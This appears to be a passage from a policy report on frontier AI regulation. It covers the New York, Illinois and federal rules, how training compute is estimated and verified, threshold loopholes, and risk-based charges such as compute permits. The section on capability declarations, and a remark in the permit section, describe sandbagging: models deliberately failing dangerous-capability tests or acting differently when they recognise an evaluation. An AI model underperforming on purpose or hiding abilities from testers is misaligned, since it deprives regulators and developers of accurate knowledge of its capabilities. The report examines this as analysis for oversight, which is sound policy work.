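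The most important rule dropped from the June version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (TechRepublic, *RAISE Act*). Under that rule, the state could have argued that a release was unlawful because the model was too dangerous, however candid the company had been about the danger. The final version has no such rule, so a company may release a model that poses a serious risk if it describes the risk truthfully and follows its own framework. The rule would have been hard to apply, since a court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable for a technology with little accident history. Still, removing it changed the law from one that restricted what developers do to one that mostly requires them to describe it.

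Legislators also removed provisions that would have made the statements easier to test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that developers would have had to keep records of safety tests while the model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. The attorney general could have seen the unredacted safety protocol on request. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law-firm analysis, adds that the protocol had to be specific enough for a reader to tell readily whether the company had followed it. The final text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which is slightly stronger than California's wording but much weaker than the original requirement.

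Legislators also changed the law's scope and lowered its penalties. The earlier version, as summarised in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, the teacher-and-student method described earlier, if this cost at least $5 million. The final law bases coverage on revenue instead and has no separate distillation rule. The earlier version would also have required companies to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which could have included a theft of model weights before anyone had used them.

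Some changes strengthened the law. The original definition of critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the final one requires more than 50. Smaller frontier developers must now provide the basic transparency report. New York also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which starts when the company determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has.

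The replacement also created a supervisor, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the DIGIT office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act lists no grounds on which DIGIT could reject a complete statement. The information the act specifies is about the company rather than its models: names, addresses, major owners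 and three contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model changes hands.

The daily fine for failing to register adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to register. It is less clear whether the state could instead ask a court to stop an unregistered company from operating. A spokeswoman gave Infobae's source no details of how the state would act against companies that don't register. For now, the register's main use besides listing the companies is to give officials a contact.

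DIGIT's other powers matter more. A company needs its agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets the company set its own schedule. DIGIT may also send those summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can consider regulations that require more, including that companies send it their frameworks and plans for sharing information after an incident. New York declarations could therefore become considerably more informative without new legislation.

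The office is very new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the office's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, although other staff in the department were already working on the law. A state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by independently evaluating advanced systems and by reviewing companies' frameworks. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. This added staff and support makes it more likely that someone competent will read what companies file.

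New York's act denies private individuals a right to sue over violations. It also leaves large frontier developers free to argue that another person or factor caused a catastrophe. A developer that files a declaration therefore does not admit fault for any later harm.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's law, the most demanding of the three, starts from the same text but also requires independent audits, so the developer is not the only judge of its own compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

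The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer, from January 2028, to hire a third party each year to audit whether it has complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

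The auditor then writes a report stating whether the company has substantially complied and describing any material deviations. The report also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

Suppose the example company's framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Under SB 53, the company states in its transparency report that this was done, and readers must decide whether to believe it. An auditor in Illinois can ask for the contract, the test results and the date executives saw them. If the tests happened a week after release, the auditor's report should describe a deviation from the framework, which is itself a violation. The attorney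 general would then have independent evidence of it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification.

The auditor does not decide whether the framework is good enough. If the company had promised only to "consider" outside testing, it could consider it briefly, decide against it and still pass. Audits may make vague frameworks more attractive, because breaches of specific commitments are easier for an auditor to find. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and the act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few of them. The act sets no penalty for a careless audit.

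Oddly, the act gives the hired auditor a clearer right to the full evidence than it gives the state. The company sends the attorney general and the state emergency agency the redacted report, and if they ask for access, it may still apply redactions. Elsewhere the act exempts any unredacted audit report in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain some.

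Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that registration starts in January 2027 and the duties to write a framework and have an audit begin a year later, so there will be no required audit to read until 2028. The same firm thinks the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. OpenAI takes the more favourable view and has endorsed the shared approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The differences in deadlines and fees are a nuisance for compliance departments, but the states agree almost completely that a developer must handle a dangerous model in whatever way its own framework commits it to.

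### When the government decides which models count

Under the state laws, a company counts operations and checks its revenue to determine whether it is covered. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

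The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

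Testing capability directly avoids one problem with compute thresholds, because a small model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers could qualify and an enormous one that was poor at it might not. That partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason, while the state laws would require a large developer to report on both.

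The government's method is also less predictable for the developer. The example company knew before training that it would exceed 10^26 FLOP, but it may not know whether it will exceed a classified threshold. The order does allow agencies to share assessments with developers where appropriate. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's publicly available criteria. Secrecy is justified because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might teach attackers something, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

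The bigger difference is who is at fault when a model ends up in the wrong class. A company that miscounts its compute and fails to declare is responsible for the mistake. But if the NSA tests a model and decides that it falls below the threshold, and the model later helps someone shut down a power grid, the company can cite the agency's judgement. Designation therefore moves some responsibility to the government. The order gives the public very little with which to hold either the company or the government to account, because the assessment is classified and the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

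Designation under this order does not impose duties, unlike designation in the EU. The NSA's designation makes a model eligible for a review that the developer can refuse, and the order gives officials no power to demand access before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that participants may face more probing questions about their training data, model architecture and test results, which is a reason to decline.

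How voluntary the framework is in practice is debatable. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary "with mandatory implications". The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After that, a company might prefer to show officials its next model early, even if the order doesn't require it. Such pressure can change behaviour, but it depends on the administration's attitude at the time and doesn't give companies a settled account of their duties.

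Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments resemble parts of the Illinois law, but the accord is not legally enforceable. Under the Illinois law, dropping the external auditor would be illegal from 2028.

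Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Neither the June order nor the accord contains a compulsory declaration that such a body could enforce. The order does direct the attorney general to prioritise existing computer crime laws, but those apply to people who misuse AI to break into systems, whether or not a developer declared anything about the model.

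### Evaluations that cannot stop a release

Congress could make the testing compulsory without creating a licence. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed one such design, in which developers must submit models for evaluation before release but the evaluator cannot block the release. The Congressional Research Service also presents mandatory testing as an option for Congress and lists bills that would require evaluations before deployment. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, but they did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

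Even without a veto, the evaluator would write the declaration, so the example company could no longer choose which dangers to test for or how to word the result. If the evaluator found that the model gave substantial help with a nerve agent, executives could still release the model, but they would know that an official document recorded the finding. How much that restrained them would depend on who saw the document, because customers, investors and journalists can exert little pressure over a confidential warning.

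Without a veto, evaluators can report doubts frankly because doing so does not automatically cost a company months of sales, and a slow agency cannot hold up a harmless model indefinitely. But in the rare case where the evaluator is right and the company is reckless, the law provides no way to act on the evaluator's warning.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct violations, which none of the three American states' laws expressly allows. But the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

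China's system gives officials the most control. Its 2023 interim measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the internet regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the filing works much like a licence. The assessment focuses heavily on the content a service produces, including political content that the state forbids. The duty depends on offering a service to the public, so a powerful model that a Chinese company used only for its own research would largely be exempt.

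## Can declared compute and capability be checked?

An official can roughly check a declared compute figure, given a few facts about the model or the hardware. Capability claims are harder to check, because the result of a test depends on who ran it and how hard they tried. To find an undeclared training run, an authority needs information from someone other than the developer.

### Counting the operations

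A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the software makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters (its weights). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

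C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

The formula ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, but the error is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues tested it in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

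The example assumes a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so N should include only the parameters that process each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, the same training data would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds, and an official who knew only the model's total size could overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

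The other method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose the company with the 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP run uses 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 111 days. Utilisation is the easiest figure to misreport, because anything from 20% to 60% is normal. A company that used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP could declare a total below California's threshold by claiming 25% utilisation instead of 40%.

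Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which enough information was public, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean. The discrepancy doesn't matter for most models, since 3.6 × 10^25 is over the EU threshold on any reasonable estimate, but it does matter for a developer that has planned a training run to finish just below a threshold.

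### What belongs in the count

Developers now continue training models after pre-training, so the total training compute depends on which later steps count. Recital 111, in the AI Act's preamble, includes compute used for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. SB 53 includes compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

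| Activity | EU preamble | California's SB 53 | Proposal by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Named | Named | Count |
| Fine-tuning | Named | Named | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Within the general wording | Named | Count, including the model's own attempts |
| Generating synthetic data | Named | Not named | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not named | Not named | Leave out, but count the teacher's work during the student's training |
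| Abandoned experiments | Not named | Not named | Leave out |

Fine-tuning on example answers adds very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 it took about 1% as much as pre-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights according to how well it did, can add much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues admit they would probably not have expected a year earlier. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2.1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross California's threshold only because the law counts both.

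The attempts also use compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that program at that moment.

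They would exclude most synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, because a developer can store and reuse it like any other dataset. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111, but the compute used to make synthetic data is hard to count. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best one, the compute for that training example could be the amount used for one answer or for all 100. To limit paperwork, they would also let developers skip detailed tracking of steps that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for it.

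In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, that fine-tuning uses comparatively little compute, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. This position was reasonable when later steps added 1%, but it is harder to defend at 20%. Heim also co-authored the more inclusive proposal for the Joint Research Centre.

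### A first filter and four ways around it

Heim and Koessler argue for compute as a first filter largely because it is practical. The figure is available before there is a model to test, it is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can help confirm it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold mostly spares small developers. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute as long as the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

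They also consider compute hard to evade, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that weaken this argument. They wrote while Biden's reporting order was in force, but most of their analysis still applies.

A developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then add capability through heavy fine-tuning. Biden's order left unclear whether this fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from published data on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a 2% improvement, which takes about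 14.4% more compute. A much lower cut-off would cover many hobbyists and small firms, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. SB 53 has since closed most of the fine-tuning loophole by adding the developer's later training to the compute total.

**Distillation and other reuse.** A student model that learns from a stronger teacher needs less compute than one trained from scratch. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos assume savings of up to tenfold. They suggest either covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, which would bring the EU threshold down to 10^24 FLOP for those models. The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, because much of it comes from small models and some of it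 concerns reductions in model size rather than training compute. Covering students of large teachers doesn't depend on that figure, and it also works when the company never releases the teacher.

In **model expansion**, the developer trains a small model, adds untrained parameters and continues training the larger one. Published experiments report compute savings of 20% to 76%. The proposed remedy is to halve the threshold for expanded models, or to cut it to about a fifth to be cautious.

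Inference means running a finished model. A developer can improve results without more training by having the model reason for longer, or try many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26, and they would treat it as having crossed the threshold. They concede that this makes every answer expensive, so developers may not find it worthwhile as a way to avoid regulation. Erben and colleagues would not count inference after release toward a threshold aimed at developers, because it happens downstream.

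Most of these remedies make a declaration harder to check. An official needs two numbers to apply the plain formula, but a discount for distillation or expansion also requires knowing which technique the developer used and how much training it replaced, which the developer can always dispute. The EU's power to designate a model on grounds other than compute is a simpler remedy. California has no equivalent power, so SB 53 does not cover a capable model that stays below 10^26 FLOP.

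### How many models the thresholds capture

A threshold that is right for today's models will cover many more in a few years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each one. They first project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then assume that the year's largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training total, and divide the rest among smaller models according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Running the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions gives these cumulative totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

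| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method reproduces the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but it was fitted to data that included those years, so the match is weaker support than it seems. The totals also differ from the number of regulated models, because some of the models counted will never reach the EU market and the underlying database leaves out less prominent ones.

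*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both forecasts use Epoch AI's database.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of 33 models that have crossed the EU threshold, and it can't rule out another 22. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list is too old to test the forecast for 2026, but 33 models by mid-2025 fits a forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of 2025. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the Claude estimate speculative.

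Outsiders know little about how much compute went into these models. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For several of the best-known models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no figure and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they are probably over the threshold. A published declaration, even a rounded one, would replace this guesswork with a figure that the developer would have to defend.

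If the forecasts are roughly right, the Commission will have to handle dozens of new notices a year, many about models that are no longer close to the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. The threshold could instead rise with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But developers would find it hard to plan around a moving threshold, and officials could set it accurately only if the company with the largest run had declared it truthfully.

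### Checking a declared amount

Erben and colleagues separate two verification problems: a company may report too little compute, or it may not report a run at all.

To check a reported amount of compute, the regulator can compare the parameter-based estimate with the hardware-based one, and perhaps with a third based on the electricity the run used. The Commission can already request the documents it would need. One proposal is to treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

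This leaves a company close to a threshold a lot of room to understate its compute. Suppose the example company declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10^26. The declared figure would be too low by a factor of about 2.6, which is enough to escape California's law but far short of a tenfold discrepancy. Officials could ask for chip logs and the size of the dataset, but these would also come from the company. If it falsified all its figures consistently, the estimates would agree, so the comparison catches mistakes and careless lies much better than careful fraud.

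Cloud providers are a more independent source. They record how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. A regulator can use these records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used, but not how much went into a particular model. The check is much less useful when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the provider. A developer could also split a run among several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its provider for usage records and submits them as proof.

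### Finding an undeclared run

An authority looking for undeclared runs has no figure to start from, so it has to begin with the companies capable of carrying one out. Erben and colleagues describe several ways to find them:

- Cloud providers could have to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. Biden's order included a version of this for foreign customers.
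- Regulators could map large clusters from company announcements, mandatory reports, records of chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images or energy use.
- Officials could estimate a released model's compute from its test scores and question developers whose models perform suspiciously well for what they declared.
- Employees of developers and cloud providers could report violations under the EU's existing whistleblower protections.

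Owning a cluster shows only that a company could have done a large training run. Meta announced that it was buying 350,000 H100 chips. If it used them all together at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in a little over eight days. But Meta could also use them all year to rank posts and answer users' questions. A map of clusters is still useful while so few companies can afford such hardware, because it gives officials a short list of companies to question.

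Inferring compute from test scores is cheap and doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but it makes large errors. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, so an official relying on them would have wrongly accused the developer of exceeding the threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering. The method also requires test scores, which a company doesn't have to publish for a model it only uses internally.

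Employees are therefore probably the best source on secret internal runs. In the longer term, chips could log their own activity for inspectors to read. Erben and colleagues think such a system could detect both kinds of cheating, but the technology isn't ready, and chipmakers, cloud providers and governments would all have to adopt it.

### Declaring what a model can do

The developer does most of the testing behind a capability declaration, except under Trump's voluntary review. In the EU, the Commission can run further tests. The developer's advantages as a tester include knowledge of the model and access to versions without safeguards, but it also has an interest in a reassuring result.

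Even a disinterested tester has to get a model to show what it can do, a problem known as elicitation. Erben and colleagues note that scores change with the wording of the prompt, the context and the method of reasoning, and that a model may fail a task it can do because the tester set it up badly. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one.

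The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion about a model's capability. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer could truthfully report either figure, but 87% is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked. Pistillo and Villalobos report a similar effect on a mathematics benchmark, where making ten times as many attempts improved results as much as using five times the training compute.

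More training after the test can also make a declaration out of date. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and the developer's score describes only the version the developer tested. A useful declaration would state the version tested, the tools it had, the number of attempts it made and the time testers spent trying to improve the result.

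A developer can also cheat by sandbagging, which means making a model underperform on purpose. It could train or prompt the model to fail dangerous tasks during the test, or submit a weaker version than the one it sells. Access to the released model would help expose this.

Even an honest developer may misjudge a model's capability if the model recognises tests. If the model behaves more cautiously, or deliberately fails, when a task looks like an evaluation, the developer could accurately report that it failed all 50 tasks but wrongly conclude that it cannot do such tasks. The developer would probably have broken no rule, because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading ones. A model can't distort a compute figure in this way, because it can't change how many operations went into training it.

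Regulators can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. They can require developers to report test results separately from their conclusions, along with any signs that the model had recognised a test. They can also make the tests look more like ordinary use. Erben and colleagues mention having developers predict test results in advance, which shows how well they understand their model. An unexpectedly low score would then call for an explanation. Testers can also train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, though a jump might mean either that the model was hiding the ability or that it learns quickly.

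### Triggers other than compute

Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and the capability tests that measure danger more directly are easy to get wrong, so some proposals attach duties to the company instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, with triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Accountants already check company accounts, and the company remains covered if it distills a model or shifts compute to inference. A company-based rule can also cover models that the company uses only internally.

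Erben and colleagues discuss a threshold based on what a model cost to train, but point out that nobody has settled whether salaries and failed experiments belong in the total. Computation also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum buys more training over time. A revenue threshold is easier to verify but misses well-funded start-ups with few customers. A company-based trigger determines only who has to declare, so officials would still need a way to decide which of the company's models to examine.

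Combining triggers is the obvious compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised against relying on compute alone. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, but its revenue test only narrows the law. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed publishing the perplexity of its base models (models after pre-training but before fine-tuning) as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

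Perplexity captures improvements that a FLOP count misses, because better data or a more efficient design lowers it even if compute stays the same. Erben and colleagues show, with data on 231 models, that it also falls fairly steadily as training runs grow. But it depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens, and it drops if the text was in the training data. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same fresh text and adjust for differences in how their models tokenize it. A regulator could keep such a text secret and run the test itself, which would make this one of the easier declarations to verify. The test would still leave out everything the developer adds after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, tools and extra inference.

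## What charges could follow a declaration, and would developers still declare?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not charge a developer more for declaring a more dangerous model. New York will make large frontier developers pay for the office that regulates them, but the amount doesn't depend on risk. Writers on AI policy have suggested charges that do depend on risk, mostly borrowed from carbon markets, insurance and banking. Any of these could change who pays for risk, which a declaration alone does not do. They would also give a company a reason to understate its compute or its models' dangers, so it matters whether a developer that cared only about money would still declare truthfully.

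| Design | What the company declares | What it pays | Who receives the money | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act assessment | Its identity, owners and contacts | A share of the regulator's costs | New York's Department of Financial Services | Law, from January 2027 |
| Risk-weighted compute permits | Training compute and safeguards | The price of its permits | The government at auction, or developers with permits to sell | Proposal |
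| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the insurer asks about | A premium | An insurer, or a mutual owned by developers | Proposal |
| Catastrophe bonds | Audited safety measures | Yearly interest, including a safety surcharge | Investors | Proposal |
| Shared residual liability | Compute, model size and revenue | Part of the damages a rival cannot pay | Victims | Proposal |
| Surcharges after an event | Depends on the scheme | A levy on later insurance premiums | The government | Analogy with terrorism insurance |
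| Extra capital | Measures of size and risk | Nothing directly, but it must raise more of its funds from shareholders | Nobody, unless there are losses to absorb | Analogy with banking |

### A bill for the regulator's costs

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, has the Department of Financial Services divide the direct and indirect costs of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The act sets no amount and does not say what the shares are proportional to. The department could presumably settle this by regulation, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking authority as broad.

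The choice of formula matters a good deal to the smaller companies. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and ten companies have to register. Equal shares would be $1 million each. If each company paid in proportion to its revenue, one with $20 billion would pay 40 times as much as one with $500 million.

Neither formula would make the assessment a surcharge in the sense used here. The disclosure statement doesn't cover how dangerous a company's models are, so a careless company and a careful one of the same size would pay the same amount. The total also cannot exceed the cost of running the scheme, which is tiny compared with the harm the act addresses.

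Sharing a fixed cost also gives registered companies a reason to tell the department about any company that fails to register. If five companies split the bill equally, each pays 20%, but if one doesn't register, the other four pay 25% each.

### Permits for compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes a stronger design. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would set a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme. Part of the revenue from auctioning permits would fund audit and evaluation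 capacity in countries that lack it.

If one permit covered 10^25 FLOP and cost $1 million, the example company's 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP run would need 23 permits before weighting. The prices and multipliers here are hypothetical.

| | Weak safeguards | Average safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk multiplier | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Permits needed | 34.5 | 23 | 18.4 |
| Cost | $34.5 million | $23 million | $18.4 million |

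Moving from weak to strong safeguards saves $16.1 million, so the company would gain if the improvement cost less than that. Jack Clark estimates that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million to $100 million, which puts the cost of the run at $161 million to $230 million. The permits would add 8% to 21% to that cost, a noticeable increase but probably not enough to stop the run.

Charging for compute also rewards under-reporting. Under a simple notification rule, the company gains nothing by declaring 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2.3 × 10^26, because both figures are over the EU and Californian thresholds. Under the permit scheme, the lower figure saves eight permits before weighting, or $12 million at the highest multiplier. The company could reach that figure by understating its chips' utilisation while staying within the normal range. Because every unit of compute has a price, an inspector has to check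 that the figure is accurate, not only which side of a threshold it falls on. Developers would also have a reason to make a model perform badly when it is evaluated on dangerous tasks, because a poor result could earn them a lower multiplier.

Christoph's main evidence is the EU's carbon market, which started in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. This is decent evidence that a cap can reduce what it caps, but weaker evidence about AI risk because, as Christoph concedes, compute is not the same as harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while 10^25 FLOP might produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

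A compute market would also have very few traders. The US Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to cross the thresholds in its reporting rule, whereas the carbon market covers thousands of sites. With so few buyers, a rich developer might buy permits mainly to keep them from a rival.

Token taxes serve a different purpose from compute permits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the tokens a model processes for customers at a percentage of their price. The AI company would pay the tax to the government where the customer uses the model. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers and income taxes fell. It would apply only to sales to final consumers, not sales between businesses.

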